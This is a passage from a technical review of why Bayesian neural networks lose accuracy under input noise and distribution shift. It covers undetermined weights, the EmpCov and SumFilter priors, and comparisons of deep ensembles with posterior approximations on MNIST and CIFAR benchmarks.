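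### Why averaging does not cancel the disturbance

Across the posterior, the disturbance is as often positive as negative, so in a linear model it averages out. Izmailov and colleagues show that in Bayesian linear regression with a zero-mean prior, the average prediction equals the MAP prediction even on shifted inputs. Only the uncertainty grows, as it should.

A ReLU neuron sets negative values to zero, so the positive and negative disturbances no longer balance. If a neuron's input would be exactly 0 without the noise, its disturbed input is a standard Gaussian. This input is negative in half the sampled networks, where the neuron outputs 0, and positive in the other half, where it averages about 0.80 and passes through unchanged. The average output is therefore 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, while the MAP neuron outputs 0. The bias is largest for neurons near their threshold. A neuron with an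 undisturbed input of 2 would output 2.01 on average, and one with an input of −2 would output 0.01.

The Bayesian average also combines the sampled networks only after each has passed its own disturbed values through the remaining layers and computed its own label probabilities. Averaging these probabilities can recover the correct label if the networks' errors are scattered over many labels, but not if most of the networks give the same wrong label the highest probability.

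Proposition 1 of the paper concerns a formerly black pixel that becomes very bright. The pixel's intensity multiplies a set of random weights, and ReLU layers pass large values on in proportion. Beyond some intensity, a sampled network's predicted label generally depends only on the network's weights, not on the rest of the image. The MAP network ignores the pixel at any intensity. The proof assumes that the other weights are bounded, which is not strictly true under a Gaussian prior. It also does not estimate how much accuracy falls at moderate levels of noise.

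Some of this behaviour follows directly from the model. Under an independent Gaussian prior, a corner pixel is as likely to matter as one in the centre, and the training images contain no evidence against that. A Bayesian network with this prior should therefore be less certain when corner pixels light up. People know that the corners don't affect which digit it is, but the prior does not include that knowledge.

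### Linear dependence among the inputs

If always-black pixels were the only problem, one could simply delete them. But the same thing happens whenever the training inputs are linearly dependent.

Suppose two pixels always have the same intensity. Their contribution to the neuron is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ = x₁(w₁ + w₂), so the training data constrain only the sum of the two weights. If the sum has to be 0.2, the MAP estimate sets both weights to 0.1, because that minimizes the sum of their squares. One posterior sample might have weights of 0.2 and 0, and another 0.05 and 0.15. All three pairs give the neuron the same input on the training images. If noise then raises the first pixel by 1 and lowers the second by 1, the neuron's input doesn't change in the MAP network, but it rises by 0.2 in the first sample and falls by 0.1 in the second.

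Proposition 2 covers the general case. Suppose some fixed combination of the inputs has the same value in every training image:

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_m x_m = c₀

Scale the constants so that the squares of c₀ to c_m add up to 1, and form the matching combination of the neuron's weights and bias:

u = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c_m w_m − c₀b

The proof rotates the coordinates of the weight space so that u becomes one of them. An independent Gaussian prior with equal variances has the same shape in every direction, so u has the same prior as a single weight and is independent of the other coordinates. In the rotated coordinates, the input that multiplies u is c₁x₁ + … + c_m x_m − c₀, which is zero for every training image. Lemma 1 therefore applies to u as it does to the weight of a black pixel. The posterior of u is the same as its prior, and its MAP estimate is zero. If c₁x₁ + … + c_m x_m differs from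 c₀ by d in a test image, the neuron's input changes by d × u.

In one special case, an input is constant but not zero, so its weight has the same effect as the bias. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a similar example from logistic regression, in which one input hardly varies in training. Its effect is almost indistinguishable from the intercept, so the posterior allows both low and high values for its coefficient.

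Linear combinations matter here because fully connected and convolutional layers compute them. Izmailov and colleagues also analyse a simple architecture that multiplies powers of its inputs. In that architecture, a constant product rather than a constant sum leaves a weight undetermined.

Real inputs are often only nearly dependent. Bayesian linear regression gives a sense of how near is near enough. If the inputs vary along some direction with standard deviation s, the posterior variance of the weight in that direction is approximately

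1 / (1/α² + n s²/σ²)

where α is the prior standard deviation, n the number of training examples and σ² the variance of the noise in the labels. With α = 0.1, n = 60,000 and σ = 1, the results are:

| Spread of the inputs along the direction (s) | Posterior standard deviation of the weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.097 |
| 0.1 | 0.038 |
| 1 | 0.004 |

If the training inputs vary by only 0.01 along a direction, the weight for that direction is almost as undetermined as if they did not vary at all. More training data would eventually determine the weight, but no amount of data would if the inputs never varied along that direction.

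The same reasoning may explain why Bayesian networks did so badly with very little training data. Fifty MNIST images can differ along at most 49 independent directions, but each image has 784 pixels. The data therefore leave every first-layer neuron's weights undetermined along at least 735 directions, and ordinary test digits will vary along many of these. Izmailov and colleagues suggest this explanation for their small-data results but did not test it in detail.

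### Image patches in convolutional networks

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. A weight that multiplies a black corner pixel at one position multiplies a pixel in the middle of the digit at another, so black pixels don't necessarily leave any of the filter's weights undetermined.

A convolutional layer does the same calculation as a fully connected layer applied separately to every small patch of the image. Proposition 3 extends the earlier result to these patches. If a fixed combination of pixel values is the same in every patch of every training image, the matching combination of filter weights and bias keeps its prior distribution. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so fine patterns of alternating light and dark are rare, but noise introduces them.

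This disturbance can be smaller for a convolutional neuron. The filters in these experiments covered 5 × 5 pixels, so on greyscale images each had 25 weights. Even if the training data determined none of them, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would disturb the filter's output by only 0.5 under the same prior. The undisturbed outputs may be smaller too, so the comparison doesn't show how vulnerable convolutional networks are.

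### The principal-component test

Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in a dataset, called components, and ranks them by how much the data vary along each. The data hardly vary along the last components. If the explanation is right, the posterior of the weights along these components should match the prior.

Izmailov and colleagues projected the first-layer weights of their MNIST networks onto principal components, computed from whole images for the fully connected network and from image patches for the convolutional one. Along the low-variance components, the HMC samples followed the prior distribution almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero.

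They then added noise to the test images only along selected components. With noise along the 50 components of highest variance, the Bayesian average and the MAP estimate lost similar amounts of accuracy. With noise along the 50 components of lowest variance, the MAP estimate was very robust and the Bayesian average was not. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism, because the two methods differed only where the theory predicts they would.

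This also helps explain why noise is more harmful than geometric changes. Gaussian noise adds about the same variance along every component, including those that were constant in training. Moving a digit sideways barely changes the kinds of 5 × 5 patches in the image, so a convolutional network receives few new patterns. A fully connected network is less protected, because the move can brighten pixels that were black in training.

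### Why cruder methods escape

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several approximate MAP estimates. Each has small weights along the undetermined directions, so the average is also insensitive to noise in those directions. SWAG fits its Gaussian to weights from late in training, after weight decay has shrunk the irrelevant ones, so the Gaussian has little spread in those directions. Monte Carlo dropout switches off units in a network that is close to a MAP estimate. If the full network ignores a pixel because the weights on that pixel are zero, every copy with units dropped ignores it too.

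Variational inference with an unrestricted Gaussian would match the prior along undetermined directions, as the exact posterior does. The mean-field version assumes independent weights, which partly protects it from noise. For the two equal pixels, suppose the data determine (w₁ + w₂)/√2 to within a standard deviation of 0.01, while (w₁ − w₂)/√2 keeps its prior standard deviation of 0.1. Independent Gaussians must have the same width in both directions. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.014, so (w₁ − w₂)/√2 also gets 0.014, a seventh of the correct value. This underestimate makes the approximation less sensitive to noise than the exact posterior.

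This protection doesn't extend to the weights on always-black pixels. The training data leave each of these weights undetermined on its own, so mean-field inference can match the prior on them exactly. That may be one reason its performance fell between those of HMC and the MAP estimate on MNIST digits with Gaussian noise.

In a poster about the paper, Izmailov and colleagues list stochastic-gradient samplers among the methods the problem can affect. Yet one such sampler, SGLD, was the most accurate method on corrupted photographs in the earlier HMC study. This may be because only the sampler's added noise can move the weights away from zero along an undetermined direction, so a run that starts with small weights may stop before they have spread to the full width of the prior.

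These cases suggest that some approximate methods do well under noise because they misrepresent the posterior. That does not explain why a deep ensemble also beats a single MAP estimate, since both have the same protection.

### The EmpCov prior

If the posterior equals the prior along undetermined directions, a remedy is to make the prior narrow there. Izmailov and colleagues call their version EmpCov, short for empirical covariance. They first centre the training inputs so that each has mean zero, then compute the covariance matrix

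Σ = (1/(n − 1)) × (sum over training examples of x xᵀ)

and give each first-layer neuron the weight prior

p(w) = N(0, κΣ + εI)

Here κ sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the variance above zero in every direction. If the inputs don't vary along some direction p, then after centring, xᵀp = 0 for every training example, so Σp = 0 and the prior variance along p is just ε. Along a principal component with variance s², the prior variance is κs² + ε. The prior therefore allows large weights only along directions in which the training inputs vary. For convolutional layers, the covariance of the patches replaces that of the images.

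Setting ε = 0.0001 in the worked example reduces the standard deviation of the black pixels' weights from 0.1 to 0.01, so the disturbance falls from 1 to √(100 × 0.0001) = 0.1. A ReLU neuron with an undisturbed input of 0 then outputs 0.04 on average, instead of 0.40.

Computing the EmpCov prior from the training set is legitimate because it uses only the inputs, not the labels, and a classifier's likelihood takes the inputs as given. The likelihood contains no information about which inputs are familiar, so EmpCov in effect puts that information into the prior.

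### Where EmpCov helped

Izmailov and colleagues used EmpCov for the first layer and an ordinary Gaussian prior for the others. This improved the fully connected MNIST network and the convolutional CIFAR-10 network under most shifts, especially noise and the change to a new domain, and made both competitive with deep ensembles. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, EmpCov was the only prior they tested that consistently matched the ensembles' calibration and log-likelihood. But on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the Bayesian average was still less accurate than the MAP estimate.

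EmpCov helped the convolutional MNIST network less. It raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. It made little difference under changed brightness or fog, and slightly lowered accuracy on images with an added stripe.

Brightness and fog do something that zero-mean noise does not, which is to raise the average intensity of the image. They shift it by 1.44 and 0.89 standard deviations respectively. If every pixel rises by c, the output of a convolutional filter changes everywhere by

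c × (sum of the filter's weights)

If this change is large and negative, the ReLU outputs zero across the whole image and the filter's information is lost. This problem differs from the one in Proposition 3 because training patches vary in average brightness, so the data give some information about the sum of the weights but do not force it to be near zero.

Izmailov and colleagues designed a second prior for this case, SumFilter. It multiplies the usual Gaussian by a Laplace distribution, sharply peaked at zero, over the sum of the weights in each first-layer filter. With this prior, the convolutional Bayesian network matched or beat the MAP estimate on every corruption in the standard MNIST set except impulse noise and an edge-detection filter. SumFilter did not help on the separate Gaussian noise test, but EmpCov did. On the fully connected network, SumFilter improved results only for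 brightness and fog. The two corruptions needed different priors, which is a practical difficulty because a developer may not know which one to prepare for.

EmpCov assumes, sometimes wrongly, that directions with little variation in the training data are unimportant. Izmailov and colleagues imagine digits written on many different wallpapers. The wallpaper would account for most of the variation, so the prior would favour weights that respond to the wallpaper over weights that respond to the digits. They tried a family of priors in which the variance shrinks by a fixed factor from each principal component to the next. Faster shrinking helped with Gaussian noise, and slower shrinking helped with moved digits and fog.

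EmpCov has the same weakness with spurious correlations. In Shift-MNIST, the ten pixels that encode the answer vary a lot in training, so EmpCov allows large weights on them. On the fully connected network, accuracy fell from 90.8% with the Gaussian prior to 87.0% with EmpCov, and log-likelihood fell from −0.60 to −1.15. On the convolutional network, accuracy hardly changed, but log-likelihood fell from −1.33 to −1.45.

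EmpCov may also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. When a network's weights along the unused directions are near zero, its output barely changes as an input moves along them. This keeps the predicted label stable under noise, but it also removes a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Izmailov and colleagues did not report detection scores for EmpCov, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

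### Why heavier tails are not enough

Lemma 1 holds for any prior that makes the weights independent, even one that favours occasional very large weights. In the worked example, 100 weights, each with variance 0.01, produce a disturbance with variance 1 whether their distribution is Gaussian or Laplace. Researchers had reason to try heavy-tailed priors, because the weights of conventionally trained networks often have heavy tails.

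This fits the earlier finding that no standard prior prevented the losses on Gaussian noise. Izmailov and colleagues also tried a prior based on a different power of the weights' norm. It matched the MAP estimate on another type of noise and beat it on stripes, but lowered accuracy on ordinary digits.

The choice among simple priors seems to matter even less for approximate methods. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images. They used several kinds of approximate inference, including variational methods, the Laplace approximation and ensembles whose members repel each other. Changing the prior within a given method made little difference to accuracy or calibration, but changing the method made a large difference.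 They did not test shifted data, and they note that structured priors or priors over functions could behave differently. EmpCov is structured in this sense because it changes which directions have large variance, not only the shape of the tails.

### Making fewer weights random

Another remedy is to learn point estimates for most weights instead of a posterior. In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022) train ordinary weights, multiply the signal at each node by a random variable, and infer a posterior only over these multipliers. The weight of an always-black pixel can still shrink to zero, and the pixel then has no effect whatever the multiplier's value.

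Trinh and colleagues give a second reason to expect robustness. During training, the random multipliers disturb the signals inside the network much as corrupted images would, so the network learns to classify correctly despite such disturbances. To vary the disturbances more, they added a reward for entropy, or spread, in the distribution of the multipliers. More spread helped up to a point, and the best amount was larger for heavier corruption, but increasing the spread somewhat reduced performance on clean images.

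Unlike a cold posterior, which narrows the distribution, this widens it. The two results are compatible because cooling shrinks random weights that training never constrained, while Trinh and colleagues widen the noise that the network has learned to tolerate.

They tested the new method with ResNet-18 and similar networks, which are much larger than those used to test EmpCov. On corrupted images from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures, the new method had lower error and better log-likelihood than a stochastic-gradient sampler, a strong form of MAP training, and SWAG. SWAG was best on CIFAR-10. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the new method was less well calibrated than the others, but its calibration worsened less under corruption. These results show that the method can work, but the simulated corruptions may explain the gain better than the absence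 of undetermined weights.

Partly random networks apply the same idea by sampling only some of the weights. In regression experiments by Sharma and colleagues, sampling every weight lost some of the earlier gain. Undetermined weights could explain this loss, but the experiments did not isolate their effect. Bayesian-LoRA is also partly random because its pretrained weights stay fixed. Lin and colleagues tested it on a language model with seven billion weights. This is the largest test under shift among these approaches, but it was not designed to address undetermined weights and did not measure their effect.

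Priors over functions can specify behaviour away from the training data more directly, but, as with detection, someone has to choose the inputs on which to enforce the prior. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* proposes a prior that depends on both the training inputs and the test input, to increase uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. EmpCov instead makes the network less sensitive to unfamiliar changes. Increasing uncertainty suits a system that passes doubtful cases to a person, while EmpCov's approach suits one that has to classify noisy images itself.

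### Undetermined weights in deeper layers

EmpCov restrains only the first layer, but the same problem can arise in later layers. If a hidden neuron outputs zero for every training image, the weights that carry its output to the next layer have no effect on the likelihood. Given the earlier weights, Lemma 1 applies to these outgoing weights as it does to the weights of black pixels. A corrupted image may then activate the neuron and send its signal through random weights.

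Larger networks may have many more such directions. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, study what they call prior conformity, the tendency of weights in large networks to keep their prior distribution. Their argument approximates the posterior near a good solution by a Gaussian with inverse covariance

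H = JᵀΥJ + I/τ²

Here τ² is the prior variance, the matrix J describes how each training output responds to a small change in each weight, and Υ measures how strongly the loss penalises changes in the outputs. If a direction v leaves all training outputs unchanged, then Jv = 0, so the first term disappears and the posterior variance along v equals the prior variance τ². A network with more weights than training outputs must have such directions.

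Kobialka and colleagues studied small networks using up to ten million samples from 10,000 separate chains. Weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the prior, while those in the first and last layers often did not. In networks with one hidden layer, redundant combinations of neurons became more common as the network grew. The weights still showed complex correlations, so the data could have influenced even weights whose individual distributions resembled the prior.

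Only some of these directions can harm predictions under shift. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron (including its bias) and halving the weights out of it does not change the network's output for any input, so uncertainty about that scaling is harmless. But if two neurons respond identically to every training image and differently to noisy ones, the training data determine only the sum of their outgoing weights, and the difference between those weights will affect predictions on noisy images. Kobialka and colleagues recommend the ordinary Gaussian prior, partly because it respects many of the network's symmetries. Their main experiments do not test shifted data, where the same prior can cause the failures that EmpCov was meant to prevent.

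### How much of the failure this explains

The evidence for this explanation is strongest for fully connected networks and noise. The theory predicts which directions are harmful, the test along principal components confirms the prediction, and narrowing the prior in those directions improves accuracy. The effect of cooling the posterior is also consistent with the theory. A temperature of 0.01 divides the standard deviation of an undetermined Gaussian weight by 10, so in the worked example it reduces the disturbance from 1 to 0.1, as EmpCov does. Cooling helped mainly with noise, but it also narrowed the distributions of weights that the data do determine.

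Undetermined first-layer weights cannot be the whole explanation. They do not explain the brightness failures of the convolutional MNIST network, and EmpCov did not close the gap on photographs with altered contrast. The earlier HMC study also attributed the problem to individual posterior samples fitting the training data less well. Weights that have no effect on the training outputs cannot weaken that fit, so the weaker fit must have another cause.

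*Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) proposes ShiftMatch, which adjusts the test data, not the sampled weights, so that values at different positions in the image vary together as they did in training. If noise has raised the spread along a nearly constant direction from 0.01 to 1, such a correction should bring it back to about 0.01, so that the random weights in that direction do little harm.

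ShiftMatch, applied to existing HMC samples, strongly improved results on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. This is consistent with the explanation, because the correction left the weights unchanged. But such a correction might also help conventionally trained networks, so the improvement alone does not measure how much of HMC's disadvantage comes from undetermined weights.

ShiftMatch also uses correlations in the test data, which EmpCov and an ordinary ensemble do not have access to. The size of the effect is still unclear for large Bayesian networks. They may have more undetermined directions, but they usually train with data augmentation, which the HMC experiments left out. Adding randomly shifted or noisy copies of the training images would make some of the constant directions vary, and so let the data influence weights that would otherwise keep their prior.

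## Whether the gains come from Bayesian inference or from ensembling

On most of the image benchmarks, deep ensembles did better than methods designed to approximate the posterior. This supports Bayesian deep learning if an ensemble is itself an approximate Bayesian average. If ensembling is a separate technique, the result is little evidence for Bayesian inference and may even be evidence against it. Experiments can test these two interpretations, because they imply different predictions about which changes to an ensemble should make it more robust.

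### Two readings of a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues took the ensembling view in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They relied on Minka's distinction between selecting a model and combining models, and expected combining to do better when no single network is right. They also warned, about five years before the HMC experiments, that even exact Bayesian averaging might not be robust to a change of domain.

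"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" describes a method that does not use a posterior. The ensemble's members differ only in their random initial weights and the order of their training examples. Training each member on a random resample of the data, a more traditional method, made the results worse, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples.

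Wilson and Izmailov argue that deep ensembles are a good way to carry out Bayesian averaging, because the aim is to compute the average prediction, which does not require representing the posterior accurately. Suppose a posterior has two equally probable modes, and networks in one give an image a 90% probability of showing a cat while networks in the other give it 30%. The Bayesian average is 60%. Two trained networks, one from each mode, also average 60%, while a hundred samples from the first mode average 90%.

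The ensemble matches the Bayesian average here because training reached the two modes in proportion to their posterior probability. If the second mode had only 10% of the probability, the Bayesian average would be 84%, but the two networks would still average 60%. Ordinary training does not ensure that networks reach modes in the right proportions.

Wilson and Izmailov also deny that deep ensembles combine models in Minka's sense. The members share an architecture and a training objective, so with enough data they should converge on one solution, as the posterior does. But with datasets of realistic size the members still differ, so this argument does not settle why ensembles work in practice.

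Wilson and Izmailov tested their view on a small regression problem, using 200 HMC chains as the reference. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to the reference than mean-field variational inference, which was extremely overconfident between clusters of data. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer quickly, while drawing more variational samples made almost no difference.

*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) states the assumption behind this reading, that an average of point masses at local MAP estimates can replace the true posterior. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, show that an ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging under a prior that is learned from the data and is itself a mixture of point masses. If this prior puts equal probability on K trained networks and none on any others, Bayes' rule weights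 each network by its likelihood. When all K fit the training data equally well, the weights stay equal and the Bayesian average is the ensemble's prediction.

This makes the ensemble formally Bayesian, but it gives little reason to expect robustness. The Bayesian guarantee for shifted inputs holds only if the prior matches how often different relations between input and label occur, and a prior learned from the training set might not meet this condition.

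### Does closeness to the posterior make a method robust?

If ensembles work because they approximate the posterior average, methods that approximate it better should work even better. Seligmann and colleagues compared the predictions of many methods with those of the published HMC samples for CIFAR-10. They measured the distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of label probabilities. If HMC gives two labels 70% and 30% and another method gives them 90% and 10%, the distance is 0.2.

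The table gives the average distance from HMC on clean photographs and at the heaviest distortion. The last three columns are also for the heaviest distortion.

| Method | Distance from HMC: clean | Distance from HMC: distorted | Accuracy | Signed ECE | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.172 | 0.390 | 68.9% | −0.217 | −1.494 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.161 | 0.353 | 58.4% | −0.268 | −2.413 |
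| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.132 | 0.277 | 62.9% | −0.141 | −1.312 |
| SWAG | 0.130 | 0.277 | 69.6% | −0.012 | −0.927 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.144 | 0.310 | 73.3% | −0.075 | −0.937 |
| Ensemble of mean-field networks | 0.122 | 0.247 | 62.1% | −0.114 | −1.411 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.107 | 0.228 | 72.8% | +0.082 | −0.841 |
| Ensemble of iVON networks | 0.107 | 0.224 | 65.7% | 0.000 | −0.998 |
| HMC | 0 | 0 | 59.2% | −0.054 | −1.225 |

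Ensembles of SWAG and iVON networks came closest to HMC. The deep ensemble was closer than mean-field variational inference, as in Wilson and Izmailov's small example. But SWAG and dropout were closer than the deep ensemble, even though each describes only one mode. Covering several modes is therefore not enough to make a deep ensemble the best approximation.

Methods closer to HMC were not consistently more accurate. SWAG and dropout were equally far from HMC on distorted photographs, but their accuracies differed by almost seven percentage points. Seligmann and colleagues tested 14 approximations, counting the MAP estimate, and found almost exactly zero correlation between distance from HMC and accuracy at the heaviest distortion. HMC was less accurate than 13 of the 14.

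The log-likelihood results are more favourable, as methods closer to HMC tended to score better, with a correlation of about 0.55. This may be because the MAP estimate is severely overconfident and HMC is not, so making a network less confident tends to bring it closer to HMC and also improve its score. But the deep ensemble, SWAG and MultiSWAG all had a better log-likelihood than HMC, so copying HMC more exactly would have lowered their scores.

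The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of posterior approximation. The HMC chains give different predictions on many corrupted images, so their average may not be the true Bayesian average, as Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge. The networks also seem to have been trained differently. Seligmann and colleagues' MAP estimate reached 92.5% accuracy on clean photographs, while the single network in the HMC study, which did not use data augmentation, reached 83.4%. Differences in training may therefore explain part of the distance from HMC.

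Even so, closeness to the usual posterior probably doesn't explain why ensembles are robust to corruption. The proof about undetermined weights also supports this, because the exact posterior keeps those weights random while ordinary training makes them small.

A proponent of the Bayesian reading could reply that an ensemble approximates the Bayesian model average under a better prior. With the EmpCov prior, which constrains weights that the training data don't determine, HMC became competitive with deep ensembles under most shifts. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that the gains come from the prior and the averaging, which is no reason to approximate the posterior under the usual Gaussian prior more closely.

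### Adding the shape of each mode

A deep ensemble represents each mode of the posterior by a single point. If it works by approximating the posterior, describing the region around each point should improve it. Jordahn and colleagues tested this by comparing plain deep ensembles with ensembles that added SWAG or a last-layer Laplace approximation around each member. They used CIFAR-10 with two network sizes, CIFAR-100, sentiment classification and the prediction of a molecular property. For each of these five settings, they trained 30 networks and formed 30 different ensembles of each size, up to 20 members.

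These were the log-likelihoods and calibration errors on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images:

| Members | Deep ensemble: log-likelihood | With SWAG: log-likelihood | With Laplace: log-likelihood | Deep ensemble: ECE | With SWAG: ECE | With Laplace: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.022 | −0.960 | −0.997 | 0.066 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| 2 | −0.885 | −0.863 | −0.884 | 0.019 | 0.037 | 0.032 |
| 5 | −0.799 | −0.802 | −0.813 | 0.034 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
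| 10 | −0.770 | −0.782 | −0.792 | 0.044 | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| 20 | −0.755 | −0.772 | −0.779 | 0.049 | 0.079 | 0.082 |

Both Bayesian approximations helped a single network but made ensembles of five or more members slightly worse. This effect was small compared with that of adding members. SWAG lowered the log-likelihood of a twenty-member ensemble by 0.017, while going from one member to twenty raised the log-likelihood of the plain ensemble by 0.267.

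The other settings mostly followed the same pattern. Jordahn and colleagues ranked five methods by log-likelihood, where 1 is best, and averaged the ranks over the settings. For single networks, SWAG had an average rank of 1.4 and the MAP estimate 4.6. With 20 members, the plain ensemble averaged 2.2 and the SWAG ensemble 3.1. On the molecules, adding SWAG still helped a little with 20 members, but an ensemble that used only the centre of each SWAG Gaussian did even better.

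Those centres are the weight averages used in MultiSWA. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of 20 of them had a log-likelihood of −0.754, slightly better than the −0.772 with the full Gaussians. Some of SWAG's benefit therefore comes from finding better weights for each network, which doesn't require averaging over a posterior. Wilson and Izmailov likewise found that MultiSWA beat ordinary deep ensembles on blurred photographs with the same compute for training and prediction.

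Jordahn and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the poor results of large Bayesian ensembles. More samples would not have helped, because performance had stopped improving by 200. Unequal weighting would not have helped either, because weights fitted to validation data came out almost equal. On both CIFAR datasets, narrowing the distributions around the members usually improved the log-likelihood, but in some SWAG ensembles on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width gave better results than either the full width or zero width.

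A likely cause is underconfidence. Ensembling can produce it when the members are already well calibrated, and Jordahn and colleagues had tuned each approximation for use on its own. They also point out that SWAG and the Laplace approximation are crude, so the results don't show that an accurate description of each mode would do harm.

The Bayesian ensembles kept a very small advantage in detecting foreign inputs even with ten or twenty members, and the best approximation depended on the dataset and network. Jordahn and colleagues did not measure accuracy or calibration on shifted inputs with known labels. Seligmann and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results partly fill that gap. MultiSWAG had a worse log-likelihood than the deep ensemble on clean photographs (−0.258 against −0.174) but a better one under the heaviest distortion. Its accuracy was slightly lower in both cases. Lower confidence probably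 explains most of this reversal, since it worsens log-likelihood on familiar images and improves it when many predictions are wrong.

### A larger network instead of an ensemble

A larger single network is another way to improve predictions. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that it can provide the same benefits under shift. Their argument begins with an identity for the Brier score, summed over labels:

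average Brier score of the members − Brier score of the ensemble = variance of the members' probabilities, summed over labels

Suppose two networks give the correct one of two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. Averaging their predictions gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 and a score of 0.18, an improvement of 0.08. This equals the variance of the networks' probabilities, 0.04 for each label, summed over both labels. The ensemble therefore improves on its members' average Brier score by exactly the amount they disagree, as measured by this summed variance.

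As expected, the ensemble members disagreed more on shifted inputs, but members are also individually less certain on such inputs. When Abe and colleagues compared shifted and unshifted images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was nearly the same. Samples from a true posterior should still disagree more on shifted inputs, and in a separate test with exact Bayesian inference they did, even after a similar correction. Abe and colleagues conclude that the members of an ensemble are not true posterior samples, though the ensemble could still be a biased approximation of the Bayesian average.

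Abe and colleagues then asked whether ensembles lose less performance under shift than single networks. A single network's accuracy on the original dataset closely predicts its accuracy on a shifted one. A method has "effective robustness" if its accuracy under shift is higher than this relation predicts. The researchers fitted the relation to 137 single networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, and compared it with the relation for ensembles of four networks. The shifted data included newly collected photographs and artificial corruptions.

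Ensembles that predicted better under shift also predicted better on ordinary data, and the relation was almost the same as for single networks. This held for accuracy, log-likelihood and the Brier score, and ensembles that mixed architectures did no better. HMC departs from this pattern, since it beat a single network on clean photographs but lost to it under many corruptions.

One wider network and an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had nearly identical Brier scores, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.210 on newly collected ones. They also tended to improve on a single ResNet-18 on the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new images.

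This seems to conflict with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that the wider networks they tested did no better than the originals under medium or heavy distortion. But Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that matched the ensemble on ordinary data, and Ovadia and colleagues' doubling of the filters may not have produced such a match. Ovadia and colleagues also measured calibration by ECE. Abe and colleagues found that a network's ECE on ordinary data hardly predicts its ECE under shift, so they used a related measure based on squared errors. Ensembles had no special advantage on that measure, but this does not rule out an advantage in ECE.

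Finding a single network that matches an ensemble can be difficult, as Abe and colleagues acknowledge. Jordahn and colleagues' results on clean CIFAR-10 images are an example. The larger of their two networks, which has more than ten times as many weights as the smaller one, reached 94.7% accuracy and a log-likelihood of −0.215 on its own. Two of the smaller networks together had the same accuracy and a better log-likelihood, −0.175. The large network may have done better with different training, but a practitioner would also have to find that training.

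Ensembling helped the larger network at least as much as the smaller one. Going from one member to twenty improved the larger network's log-likelihood by 0.095, compared with 0.083 for the smaller network. Both networks are small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about very large models. Ensembles also need members that differ, and the DistilBERT results suggest that this may be hard to achieve when all members start from the same pretrained weights.

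### Costs in training and use

The table shows roughly how much of the computing resources each method needs relative to one ordinary network. The training times come from Seligmann and colleagues, and the Bayesian methods use ten samples per prediction, as in their tests on natural shifts.

| Method | Training time | Stored copies of the weights | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
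| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| SWAG | 1–1.5 | about 30 | 10 |
| Variational inference, last layer | 1.6–3.7 | slightly over 1 | slightly over 1 |
| Variational inference, all layers | 5–6 | 2 | 10 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A deep ensemble takes a lot of computation to train, but in this comparison it needs fewer passes per prediction than dropout or SWAG. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) similarly reports that ensembles need about as much computation per prediction as other approximate Bayesian methods. Training and running the members in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. Ovadia and colleagues found only small further gains under shift from using more than five members, even with 50.

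Combining SWAG with an ensemble takes far more memory and computation than ensembling alone. In most of Jordahn and colleagues' settings, each SWAG approximation stored about 100 copies of the weights, so 20 members needed about 2,000 copies, compared with 20 for the plain ensemble. They used 200 forward passes per prediction instead of 20. They also tried 21 learning rates for each trained network. On CIFAR-100, each attempt lasted as long as the original training, so for each network the search took as much training as 21 more networks.

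Even without that search, training another network was a better use of the extra computation. One CIFAR-100 network with SWAG took about as many passes through the data as two ordinary networks, but its log-likelihood was lower, at −0.960 against −0.885 for the pair. A last-layer Laplace approximation is more attractive for a device that can store only one network, but the memory it needs depends on the version. The diagonal version adds only one number per last-layer weight, and it reduced the calibration error of Jordahn and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network from 0.033 to 0.016. On CIFAR-100 they used the full version, which reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.025. That version stores a matrix with a row and a column for every last-layer weight, and with 100 classes the matrix takes far more memory than the network itself.

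## Distribution shift in medical diagnosis
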